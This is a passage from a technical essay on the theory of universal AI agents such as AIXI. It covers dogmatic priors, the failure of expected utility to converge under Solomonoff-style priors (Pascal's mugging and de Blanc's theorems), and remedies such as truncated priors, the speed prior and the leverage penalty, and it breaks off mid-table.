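Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the probability of ν stays at 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. If the agent departs from π, its expected reward is zero under ν and at most 1 under ξ, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Its overall expected reward from departing is therefore at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as π's expected reward is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal choice. The agent will stick with a policy that earns 0.02 even if another would earn 1. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic, because the prospect of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary policy.

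The prior barely affects prediction. On any data that the agent sees while following π, the probability under ξ′ is 0.505 times the probability under ξ, so the total log loss of ξ′ is less than 1 bit higher than that of ξ, however long the agent acts. ξ′ also gives the true environment a positive weight if it is computable, so satisfying Cromwell's rule does not prevent bad decisions. The agent still decides badly because it never collects the available evidence that would correct the prior.

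The same construction works when the agent's task is prediction itself. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. With a prior dogmatic about this policy, AIXI keeps getting only a third of the bits right, although guessing at random would get about half. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

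Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that maximises reward over only its first m steps. Suppose each action is either 0 or 1. Their universal machine uses the first m bits of its program to modify the agent's actions. A 0 bit leaves the corresponding action unchanged and a 1 bit switches it. Under the universal prior these bits are fair coin flips, so the actions that reach the environment are random whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

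These universal machines are contrived. The one used for the indifference prior has no program of m bits or fewer, and it has to change if the agent's lifetime gets longer. A more natural machine might well produce sensible behaviour, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter note that requiring the machine and some standard machine to be able to imitate each other with short programs only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to derive natural weights from how easily machines imitate one another, which failed because the probability distribution he sought does not exist.

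The choice of machine has only a limited effect on M's total log loss, but a bad choice can prevent AIXI from ever discovering a better policy.

### Which claims about AIXI survive

Before these results, one argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. If two policies act differently after some history, some computable environment produces that history, then gives reward forever if the next action is the first policy's and no reward otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well as the first in every environment.

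Another argument was that AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same prior as the measure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can get nearly the highest score if the measure uses a suitable universal prior.

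| Claim | What Leike and Hutter report |
|---|---|
| AIXI learns the true value of its own policy | True, with probability 1 |
| No policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | True of AIXI, but also of every other policy |
| AIXI has the highest average reward across environments | True only for the prior that AIXI itself uses |
| In every computable environment, expected reward approaches the best possible | No policy achieves this |
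| In every computable environment, the average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero | False for AIXI, but true for an agent that explores more |

AIXI-like agents have stronger guarantees in some restricted settings. In one such setting, the current state determines the probability of each possible result of an action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, its expected reward approaches the best possible. These environments contain no permanent traps, so an early mistake cannot rule out later success.

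Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, an agent that adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI, for the full range of computable environments. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero whichever universal machine defines its prior. However, the best possible reward at each step depends on the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet this standard even after falling into a trap where no action earns much. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must sometimes take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what standard of optimality a general agent should meet.

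## When expected utility fails to converge

AIXI's total reward has an upper limit, but many people's values have none. If every additional happy life is worth as much as the last, then for any possible world there is a better one. With such values, expected utility under Solomonoff's prior can fail to converge, because very short programs can describe very large payoffs.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the problem with a story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the demand is refused. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

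The stranger is almost certainly lying. A program that makes the threat true has to describe our world, a larger world around it with enough computing power for the simulation, and a connection between that larger world and the stranger. Suppose this takes a billion bits. The program's weight is then 2 to the minus one billion, which has about 300 million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. But even 3↑↑4, a tower of four threes that is much smaller than the stranger's number, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the program's weight removes only about 300 million of them. The expected number of deaths from refusing is therefore enormous, so an agent that minimises expected deaths hands over the money.

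The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to believe in God even if God is unlikely to exist. One standard reply is that other possible gods would punish the same belief, and that infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Yudkowsky noted that finite stakes cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Some commenters thought that they might match, since the stranger could just as well kill the people after receiving the money. But even if paying reduced the probability of the deaths by only one part in a googol (10¹⁰⁰), the expected number of lives saved would lose only another 100 digits, which makes no practical difference. One commenter argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which would be enough to keep the probabilities from matching.

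Another commenter objected that anyone who takes such threats seriously can be exploited by whoever names the largest number. This is a good reason to reject the conclusion, but it does not identify a mistake in the calculation. Yudkowsky also rejected the conclusion, saying he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution that satisfied him. A person would laugh at the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built on an approximation to Solomonoff induction would act on the calculation.

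Programs that describe such worlds have positive weight even if nobody makes a threat, so they already contribute to the expected utility of every option. The stranger's threat alone has an extremely large but finite expected loss. When an agent considers every program, there is no largest payoff, and the expected utility may not be a finite number.

### A series of happy lives

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a family of programs, one for each whole number m. Each program first prints everything the agent has observed so far from a stored list. It then calculates f(m) = m↑↑↑m and simulates the same long, happy human life f(m) times. Suppose each simulated life adds 1 unit of utility. The programs differ only in m, so the length of each is a constant C plus the number of bits needed to specify m.

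Writing m in binary takes about log₂ m bits, which suggests a weight of 2⁻ᶜ/m. This is slightly too high, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … exceeds every finite number, while the weights can add up to at most 1. The program also has to mark where m ends. A simple way of doing this doubles the number of bits, which lowers the weight to about 2⁻ᶜ/m². More efficient codes come closer to 1/m, but even with the simple code the expected utility includes the sum

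$$2^{-C}\left(\frac{f(1)}{1}+\frac{f(2)}{4}+\frac{f(3)}{9}+\cdots\right)$$

If C is a billion, the first two terms are negligible, because f(1) is 1 and f(2) is 4. The third term contains 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, and dividing it by 9 and by 2 to the power of a billion barely affects it. The fourth term is so large that the third is negligible by comparison. The running total therefore grows without bound.

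The sum can diverge even when the payoff grows much more slowly. If f(m) were m³, for example, the terms would be 2⁻ᶜ times 1, 2, 3 and so on. More evidence does not help, because each of these programs contains the agent's whole record, so no observation can rule out the whole family. A longer record makes C larger, but no finite C makes the sum converge.

The example assumes that running the same life twice is worth twice as much as running it once. It also assumes that the program calculates f(m) in a workspace outside the "real" world it creates. Neither assumption seems essential. If a utility function assigns provably high values to some worlds, a program can search for a world with utility above any given level and then create it. The search would have to rely on proofs, since simulating bad worlds might create suffering that counts against the result.

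### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a general result that does not depend on what the outcomes are. The environment, according to de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, is an unknown function h that takes a whole number and returns another. The input represents the agent's action and the output its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. It now considers an untested input k, whose expected utility is

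$$EU(k)=\sum_{f}p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

Here each f is a hypothesis about h, p(f) is its probability, and U gives the utility of each possible output. The theorem has three assumptions:

| Assumption | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| The hypotheses include every computable possibility | Every function that a program computes for all inputs, and that agrees with the known results, has positive probability |
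| The probabilities are not too small | A program can calculate a number p̄(n) for every program n. If program n computes one of the functions above, p̄(n) is positive and no greater than that function's probability |
| The utilities are large enough | A program can calculate a function Ū that has no upper limit in size, and the size of U(y) is at least the size of Ū(y) for every output y |

If all three hold, the sum does not converge for any untested input.

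The second assumption requires only a computable lower bound because, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also observes, no computable prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence. A lower bound is easy to find for priors like Solomonoff's. A program of length ℓ has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), which another program can calculate from ℓ without knowing whether the first program ever stops.

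The third assumption covers every unbounded computable utility function, since such a function can serve as its own lower bound. This includes functions that grow very slowly, such as the number of digits in y, and functions that are always negative, because the assumption concerns only absolute values. If a utility function is bounded, say between −100 and 100, every expected utility lies within the same bounds. De Blanc therefore concludes that, for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

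### How the proof works

The proof starts with a relative of the busy beaver function. Put all programs in a numbered list and run each of them on the input k. Let B(j) be the largest output from any of the programs up to number j that stop. With invented outputs, the list might begin like this:

| Program j | Output on input k | B(j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | never stops | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
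| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that for some computable function g, B(j) was greater than g(j) for only finitely many j. Then we could add a large enough constant c to make g(j) + c greater than B(j) for every j. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can use its own number in the list in its calculation, so some program, numbered s, outputs g(s) + c on every input. B(s) is the largest output from the programs up to s, so it must be at least g(s) + c. This contradicts our choice of c, which made g(s) + c greater than B(s).

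The next step turns large outputs into hypotheses with large utilities. For each program n, we write a new program, numbered G(n), that contains the results of the agent's tests. It returns the known result for any tested input, and for any other input it runs program n on k and waits for an output v. It then searches for and returns the first number y for which the size of Ū(y) is at least v. For example, if Ū(y) is the square root of y, rounded down, and v is 5,000, it returns 25 million. The search always ends because Ū has no upper limit.

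If program n stops on k, the new program returns an output for every input and agrees with all the data. By the first assumption, the function it computes is one of the agent's hypotheses. If this hypothesis is true, choosing k has a utility of size at least v. When n is the program that produced B(j), the size is at least B(j).

It remains to compare this utility with the hypothesis's probability. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) among the programs n up to j, rounded up to a whole number. A program can calculate q, because it can write each new program and then calculate p̄ for it. B therefore exceeds q infinitely often. Whenever it does, the hypothesis that pays at least B(j) has a probability of at least 1/q(j), so

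$$p(f)\times|U(f(k))|\;\ge\;\frac{B(j)}{q(j)}\;>\;1$$

The same hypothesis may appear for several values of j, but not for infinitely many, because its utility for k is a single finite number while B(j) grows without limit. Infinitely many different hypotheses therefore each contribute a term of size greater than 1. The terms of a convergent series must approach zero, so this series does not converge.

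De Blanc's definition of q divides by p̄(G(n)), which may be zero or negative if program n never stops on k, because the new program built from n then gets stuck on untested inputs. A small repair is to replace any value of p̄ that is not positive with 1. This does not affect the hypotheses used in the proof, which all have positive values, and q remains computable because a program can check whether a fraction is positive. The proof does need p̄ to return a number for every program, including those that never stop, since otherwise the calculation of q could get stuck.

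The theorem does not establish how soon the large terms appear. Among the smallest machines, probability shrinks faster than output grows. BB(5) is only 4,098, and specifying a five-state Turing machine takes about 46 bits, so the machine's weight times its output is less than a billionth. But a slightly longer program can calculate 3↑↑↑3, so an agent meets payoffs that overwhelm everything else even among fairly short programs.

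### Repeated choices and endless histories

In 2009, de Blanc extended the theorem to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. Its utility function assigns a number to the entire infinite sequence of perceptions. Since a program can read only a finite part of such a sequence, he had to redefine what it means for a utility function to have no limit that a program can find.

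He calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if a program can read the beginnings of sequences and compute lower bounds on their utility, and those bounds have no upper limit. The program doesn't have to return a number for every beginning, but when it does, every continuation must have at least that much utility. Suppose the perceptions are 0s and 1s, and the utility is the length of the first run of ones, or zero if the run never ends. After reading 1110, a program can return 3 as the lower bound. Beginnings with longer runs give arbitrarily high bounds.

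The utility must also be unbounded over the futures that are still possible. In this example, an agent that has seen 111 can still receive arbitrarily high utility, so the theorem applies. Once the agent has seen 1110, its utility is 3 whatever happens next, so the theorem no longer applies.

The proof follows the same plan. To find a beginning that guarantees at least m units, de Blanc's procedure goes through all pairs of a beginning and a number of steps. For each pair, it runs the calculation on that beginning for that many steps, and it stops when a calculation finishes and gives a guarantee of at least m. A program that checked the beginnings one by one could get stuck, because the calculation may never finish for some of them. The environments in the proof repeat the agent's past perceptions, show it the beginning that the procedure found, and then repeat one fixed perception forever.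 They ignore the agent's actions, so every policy receives the same enormous utility.

De Blanc concludes that if the utility function is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is +∞ or undefined. If it is computably unbounded from below, every expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If both hold, every expected utility is undefined.

The theorem applies only to utility functions that depend on perceptions. De Blanc notes that for other utility functions, whether expected utilities are finite depends on the particular function. Assigning utility to worlds instead does not solve the problem in general, because the happy-life programs differ in what they create and not necessarily in what the agent perceives.

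*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. If the sets of possible actions and perceptions are finite, every continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's result does not apply. The utility function in the run-length example is not continuous, because a sequence that starts with a million ones and then a zero has a utility of a million, while an endless run of ones has a utility of zero.

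### Infinite and undefined expected utilities

In the abstracts of both papers, de Blanc calls the expected utilities undefined, but in many cases they are infinite. An expected utility is infinite when either the positive terms or the negative terms have an infinite total, and undefined when both do.

| Utility function | Total of positive terms | Total of negative terms | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
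| Bounded | finite | finite | finite |
| Bounded below, computably unbounded above | infinite | finite | +∞ |
| Bounded above, computably unbounded below | finite | infinite | −∞ |
| Computably unbounded in both directions | infinite | infinite | undefined |

If every option has an expected utility of +∞, they are all tied, even when one is plainly better. For example, the St Petersburg game ties with a version that adds a unit to every prize.

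In the 2007 model, expected utility is finite only for inputs that the agent has already tested, because their results are known, provided that every hypothesis in use fits the data. If utilities are never negative, every untested input has an expected utility of +∞. The agent will then prefer any untested input to the tested one with the best result, and will have no basis for choosing among the untested ones.

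With an undefined expected utility, the agent cannot even say that an option is better than one with a finite value. The standard example is the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek devised in 2004. It works like the St Petersburg game, except that a player who needs n tosses wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The expected utility is

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\cdots$$

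Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If we instead alternate one positive term with two negative ones, they sum to about 0.35. Other orders can produce any total, and the game does not require any particular order. *Perplexing expectations* (2006) argues that this makes the Pasadena game even more troublesome for decision theory than the St Petersburg game.

In de Blanc's series, infinitely many terms have a size greater than 1, so no order of adding them gives a finite total. Agreeing to add the terms in the order of a standard list of programs would therefore not help. The Pasadena series is better behaved in this respect, since its terms shrink towards zero and some orders give a finite total.

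An undefined value also spreads. If an option has any positive probability of leading to the Pasadena game, its own expected utility is undefined. Expected value theory then cannot say that the option is better than, worse than or equal to any other, and Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, points out that this includes an option identical to itself. He considers the argument that somebody might play a Pasadena game for moral stakes in the distant future, in which case all our present options would have undefined expected moral value. He does not find this conclusive. We might know that nobody will ever play the game, and even if it is unreasonable to rule out any possible outcome, it may be reasonable to rule out some possible probability distributions over outcomes. (He puts more weight on a second argument, which uses a model of how valuable life might spread in the far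 future.)

Someone who reasons with M cannot use this reply. A program can toss coins and produce results with the Pasadena game's probabilities, so worlds that contain the game have positive weight. Their weight stays positive unless the evidence contradicts them, and no current evidence can rule out a game played in the future.

The agent also cannot always compare two options by summing the differences between their utilities under each hypothesis, weighted by probability. The hypotheses in de Blanc's proof return the same output for every untested input, so they cancel out of this comparison. But a small change to these programs makes them return that output only for input k, and zero for every other untested input. If the utility of an output y is y, the same proof shows that under infinitely many of these hypotheses, the weighted utility of k exceeds that of another untested input by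 more than 1. Under infinitely many others, the second input exceeds k in the same way, so the sum of the differences is undefined.

### The 2011 counterexample

One commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that these problems come from combining a utility function with probabilities under which its expected value does not exist. An agent can have unbounded utilities without these problems as long as its prior makes extreme outcomes sufficiently unlikely. Mixing finitely many such priors, or updating one on evidence that had positive probability, preserves this property.

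An earlier LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to use a prior of this kind to refute the theorem. It proposed a list of hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, with

$$p(f_i)=\frac{3}{4^i},\qquad f_i(k)=\left(2\left(1-\frac{1}{2^k}\right)\right)^i$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the utility of each output equals the output and has no upper limit. (Some of the outputs are fractions, which de Blanc's model does not allow, but this is not the main problem.) Under the ith hypothesis, every input gives an output less than 2ⁱ, so the ith term of the expected utility is less than 3/2ⁱ and the total is less than 3. The expected utilities of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.8 and about 2.3, so the agent can rank them.

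The post violates the theorem's first assumption because its list of hypotheses omits most of the computable functions that fit the data. Its writer at first argued that a counterexample could use any set of hypotheses. Other participants replied that, under the theorem, the agent's data determine which computable functions belong to the set. One of them pointed out that, whatever inputs the agent has tested, some computable function agrees with f₄ on all of them and differs from it everywhere else. The data cannot distinguish the two functions, so if f₄ is a hypothesis, the other must be as well. The writer conceded that the list omits this second function and so does not meet the assumption.

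The writer then suspected a different flaw, because uncountably many functions agree with a finite set of data and they cannot all have positive probability. But the theorem requires positive probability only for the computable functions, which are countable.

Another participant thought it was easy to oversell the theorem because of its second assumption. That assumption requires an agent to be able to calculate a lower bound on the probability of each program's hypothesis without knowing whether the program defines a hypothesis at all. A reader had suggested giving the nth hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ⁿ divided by its utility, so that every term would be at most 2⁻ⁿ. The participant replied that calculating the utility may mean running a program that never stops, so the calculation would never return a probability. Priors that shrink as utility grows are therefore mathematically possible,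 but they do not satisfy the second assumption. This limits how widely the theorem applies, but it does not help an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by length regardless of what they do.

One commenter dismissed the subject as fantasy mathematics, because we can ignore most of what happens after the end of the universe. Someone replied that this objection might apply to the 2009 theorem, which concerns endless histories, but that the 2007 theorem does not involve time. It concerns a single choice with a single result, and the sum is infinite because there are infinitely many hypotheses about that result. A participant added that a quantity that becomes infinite in the limit may also become unmanageable at a point people can reach. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a single program with a finite payoff is enough to determine the choice.

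According to the discussion, the counterexample would work if the agent assigned probability zero to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. M gives such hypotheses positive weight because a short addition to a program can make an exception for one day.

### Uncomputable hypotheses and convergence

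The programs that cause the divergence are all ordinary ones. The theorem's first assumption requires certain hypotheses to have positive probability, but it allows any others as well. In the 2007 version, the set of hypotheses may include every function from whole numbers to whole numbers, computable or not. The 2009 version likewise allows any set of environments that includes all the computable ones.

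Giving uncomputable hypotheses a positive probability does not restore convergence. Suppose an agent divides its probability equally between a prior like Solomonoff's and a single uncomputable hypothesis. The probability of each computable hypothesis falls by half, so half the old lower bound is a valid new bound. This bound is positive and computable, so the theorem still applies. The same is true if the agent gives the uncomputable hypothesis 99 per cent of the probability.

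The utilities of the new hypotheses cannot make the sum converge either. In his 2009 proof, de Blanc splits expected utility into one part for the computable environments and another for the rest. If the computable part is +∞, adding a finite number leaves it at +∞, and adding −∞ makes the total undefined. If the computable part is undefined because its positive and negative terms both have infinite totals, it stays undefined whatever is added.

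Adding a halting oracle can make the divergence more severe. The prior M′ covers programs with access to the oracle as well as every ordinary program, so all the old terms remain, with their weights changed only by a constant factor. M′ also includes short programs that use the oracle to compute BB(m), the mth busy beaver number, and then simulate that many happy lives. Their weights shrink at about the same rate as those of the earlier happy-life programs, but BB(m) eventually outgrows m↑↑↑m and every other payoff that an ordinary program can compute from m.

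For some utility functions, adding the oracle turns a finite expected utility into an infinite one. A program with the oracle can find a number so large that, under a prior over ordinary programs, the probability of any greater output is below 1/4. It can then find larger numbers for which this probability is below 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Let the utility of an output be how many of these numbers it exceeds. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value under the ordinary prior is less than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The utility grows too slowly to satisfy de Blanc's third assumption, but a program with the oracle can compute it. De Blanc's proof still works if we replace "program" with "program that has the oracle" throughout, so the expected utility under the larger prior is infinite.

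Giving uncomputable hypotheses probability zero did not cause the failure either, since they then add nothing to the sum. The zeros can still lead to bad choices, as when the agent sees no value in helping a real town because the world contains an uncomputable process. That agent's expected utilities are finite, and they would remain finite if the town had a positive probability. By contrast, the expected utilities of an agent with unbounded computable utilities fail to converge even if the world is entirely computable and the true hypothesis has a high probability.

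Any remedy for the divergence must therefore change how the agent treats computable hypotheses. De Blanc suggested that the agent could consider fewer of them or use a different utility function, and thought a bounded one might be the simplest solution.

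## Removing unlikely programs from the prior

De Blanc suggested that an agent with unbounded utilities could consider fewer hypotheses. The simplest way to do this is for the agent to choose a tiny probability threshold before any evidence arrives and assign zero probability to every computable hypothesis whose prior weight is below it.

The universal prior seems to offer a precedent for removing unlikely programs. It already assigns zero probability to halting oracles, to coins with uncomputable biases and to almost all infinite sequences. One sentence can describe a halting oracle, whereas a program that makes the threat in Pascal's mugging true might take a billion bits. Someone who accepts zero probability for the oracle seems to have no reason to reject it for the stranger's magic powers. According to this parity argument, the rule that every computable hypothesis must have a positive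 probability is arbitrary, and an agent may drop it when it causes trouble.

### What the two kinds of zero cost

One reply is to compare the log loss from keeping a hypothesis with the log loss from removing it. Suppose a computable hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If it is false, removing it lets the agent share its weight among the other hypotheses, which lowers the total log loss by at most about 10⁻³⁰ bits, no matter how much data the agent sees. If it is true, an agent that kept it loses at most 100 bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start, but the extra loss for an agent that removed it may have no limit. For example, if the true hypothesis predicts every digit and the remaining ones do no better than a fair coin, the agent that removed it loses about one bit per digit for as long as the data continue.

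If a prior omits a long program, its regret relative to that program can grow without limit. Removing uncomputable hypotheses does not carry this risk, because M's regret bound still holds against every computable predictor, including long programs.

The two kinds of zero also differ in whether a prior can avoid them. A prior can include every computable hypothesis, as M does, but it must give zero to almost all infinite sequences. M must therefore have some zeros, but that does not justify each one. A larger prior could give positive probability to the halting sequence, for example.

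### Programs that nobody can run

The comparison in log loss measures M against every computable method, although nobody could use most of them. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no one will ever write down a program of 10¹⁰⁰ bits or finish running one that takes 3↑↑↑3 steps. Defenders of M say that its zero probabilities do little harm because people can only carry out computable methods. By the same reasoning, an agent could drop the computable methods that nobody can carry out. If a prior kept only the programs that people or machines will ever run, its log loss would still exceed that of each program by at most a fixed number of bits.

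A usable method has to be computable, and any computable predictor already excludes some programs in effect. For each such predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence on which that predictor fails.

This is a good argument for dropping methods of prediction, but the programs that make expected utility diverge describe worlds. If a program runs our universe, probably nobody inside could run it in full, though people can still forecast the weather. A rule that removed every program too slow for us to run would therefore probably remove the program that runs our universe. Removing only the programs too long to write down would not help with Pascal's mugging, because programs of a billion bits would remain.

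The parity argument is stronger for choices. In the earlier example of a town on a video feed, an agent using M predicted every frame but saw no value in sending aid, because the town depended on an uncomputable process. Suppose the town depends instead on a computable process whose program is one bit too long for a cut prior. If a shorter program prints the same pictures, an agent with that prior also predicts every frame and sees no value in sending aid. The two kinds of zero probability then look alike, but this may only show that M's own zeros are a defect.

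### A cut at L bits

Suppose the agent keeps only programs of at most L bits. There are finitely many of them, so each option's expected utility is a sum of finitely many terms, which is finite if each utility is finite. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that every computable hypothesis that fits the data has positive probability.

A single hypothesis can still contribute an infinite term if it involves chance. For example, a short program can run a St Petersburg game with happy lives as the prizes. Another short hypothesis is the universal machine running on coin flips. This machine has a positive chance of running any program, however long, so if the cut keeps it, every long program still gets a positive probability.

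The agent could avoid both problems by adding the number of coin flips a program reads to the program's length. But then a record of many more than L coin tosses would almost certainly match no program of L bits or fewer. The record would have probability zero, and the agent would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes's rule. A workable rule for removing programs would have to keep the fair coin and similar laws but exclude random processes with unlimited payoffs, so it would depend on utilities as well as lengths.

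Even when every term is finite, the agent's choice can depend on L. Suppose the nth hypothesis takes n bits and has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and that if it is true, option A's utility minus option B's is (−3)ⁿ.

| L | Weighted difference from the last hypothesis | Running total | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | B |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | A |
| 3 | −3.375 | −2.625 | B |
| 4 | 5.0625 | 2.4375 | A |

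Each increase in L reverses the choice and widens the margin. A is ahead by about 6.6 million units when L is 40, and B is ahead by about 10 million when L is 41. Each new term is larger than the total of all the earlier ones, so the least probable hypothesis the agent still considers always determines the choice.

Changing the universal machine can have the same effect as changing L. If another machine makes each of these programs one bit longer, a four-bit cutoff keeps only three hypotheses, and the agent prefers B.

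The exact position of the cut matters less when the full sum converges. For example, if the difference between the options were (−1)ⁿ, the running totals would be −0.5, −0.25, −0.375, −0.3125 and so on, so the agent would prefer B at every L. The choice of L therefore matters most in some of the cases the cut was supposed to settle.

A suitable L is also hard to find. L must be large enough to keep the program for the actual world, whose length nobody knows. Adding perhaps a few thousand bits to that program would make it also simulate 3↑↑↑3 happy lives. Unless L falls within this narrow range, the cutoff removes the true hypothesis or fails to remove the enormous payoffs. An agent could avoid making its predictions worse by keeping all the probabilities and ignoring the small ones only when making decisions, but that is a different proposal from removing programs from the prior.

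### The speed prior

Some priors lower the probability of troublesome programs without setting it to zero. One way is to penalise programs for their running time. M doesn't account for running time, so a short program that takes 3↑↑↑3 steps has the same weight as an equally short one that takes ten. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber objected that M gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior under which the outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t. His reason, given in *The New AI* (2003), is that if a machine generates our data, the machine plausibly has limited resources.

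He defines the prior with a machine that has a time budget. Whenever the machine runs out of time, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the budget and tails ends the run. The machine also tosses a coin to choose each new bit of its program, and reading that bit halves the budget. Each bit therefore takes two coin tosses, one to choose it and one to restore the budget.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, confirm that a program of length ℓ that takes t steps has a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t under this prior. They propose a variant that counts the length only once:

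$$S(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. A 100-bit program that takes 2²⁰ (about a million) steps contributes 2⁻¹²⁰. The variant satisfies Schmidhuber's condition because a program that takes more than t steps contributes less than 2^(−ℓ)/t, and the values of 2^(−ℓ) sum to at most 1.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time t can make expected utility converge. Suppose that utility counts happy lives and that simulating each life takes at least one step. A program that creates N lives then has a weight of at most 2^(−ℓ)/N, so it contributes at most 2^(−ℓ) to expected utility, and all programs together contribute at most 1. This works only if t covers everything that happens in the world. Otherwise, a program could print the agent's record quickly and simulate the lives afterwards without being penalized for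 the extra time. Utility must also grow no faster than running time. If the agent cares about the number on a bank statement, a program can print the characters "3↑↑↑3" in a few steps, and the sum can diverge again.

The speed prior violates de Blanc's assumption that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on the probability of every computable hypothesis. For any program that stops after t steps, a second program can print one digit for each of those steps. Printing t digits takes at least t steps, so the probability of this output is at most 1/t. A computable positive lower bound on that probability would therefore give a computable upper limit on t, which would solve the halting problem.

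For infinite histories, the speed prior also violates the assumption that every computable environment has a positive probability. Printing n digits takes at least n steps, so the probability of the first n digits of any sequence is at most 1/n. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so even the infinite sequence of all zeros has probability zero.

The prior can still predict well when the source of the data is fast. If a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n digits, the total log loss over a million digits is at most about 140 bits, with 100 from the program's length and 40 from its running time. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n for deterministic sources that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, they prove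 that the expected number of extra errors grows no faster than √(n log n). They also prove the deterministic result for Schmidhuber's original prior, but leave the random case open.

Both priors are computable, but the best methods that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own.

An agent with a speed prior would be slow to accept theories of physics that need a lot of computation. Assuming that a deterministic program computes our universe, Schmidhuber predicted that the probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. He also predicted that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, must come from a fast pseudo-random generator that nobody has found yet, and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well because they would require exponentially growing computational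 resources.

Evidence could still change such an agent's mind in many cases. A theory that takes 2³⁰⁰ times as many steps as an equally short rival starts 300 bits behind, and experiments can supply 300 bits of evidence. They could not supply enough for a theory that takes 3↑↑↑3 times as many steps, so the agent would never accept that theory while a reasonably fast program fitted the same data.

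### The leverage penalty

The speed prior penalises every world that takes a long time to compute, even if nobody in it has unusual influence. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a narrower penalty, which Yudkowsky develops in *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013) as the "leverage penalty". It reduces the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people one person could affect if it were true.

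The rationale is that few people can have such influence. Suppose that at most ten people can be responsible for any event, and that each person's fate depends on at most ten events. Then at most 100 people are responsible for each person's fate, which gives at most 100N pairs of a responsible person and an affected person in a population of N. At most 100 people can therefore each be responsible for the fates of N others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N.

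The following table compares the penalties for three invented worlds, ignoring constant factors. The leverage penalty applies on top of the usual penalty for length.

| World | Program length | Steps | People the agent can affect | Weight in M | Weight with running time | Weight with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 bits | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Large, with an ordinary agent | 100 bits | 2³⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ |
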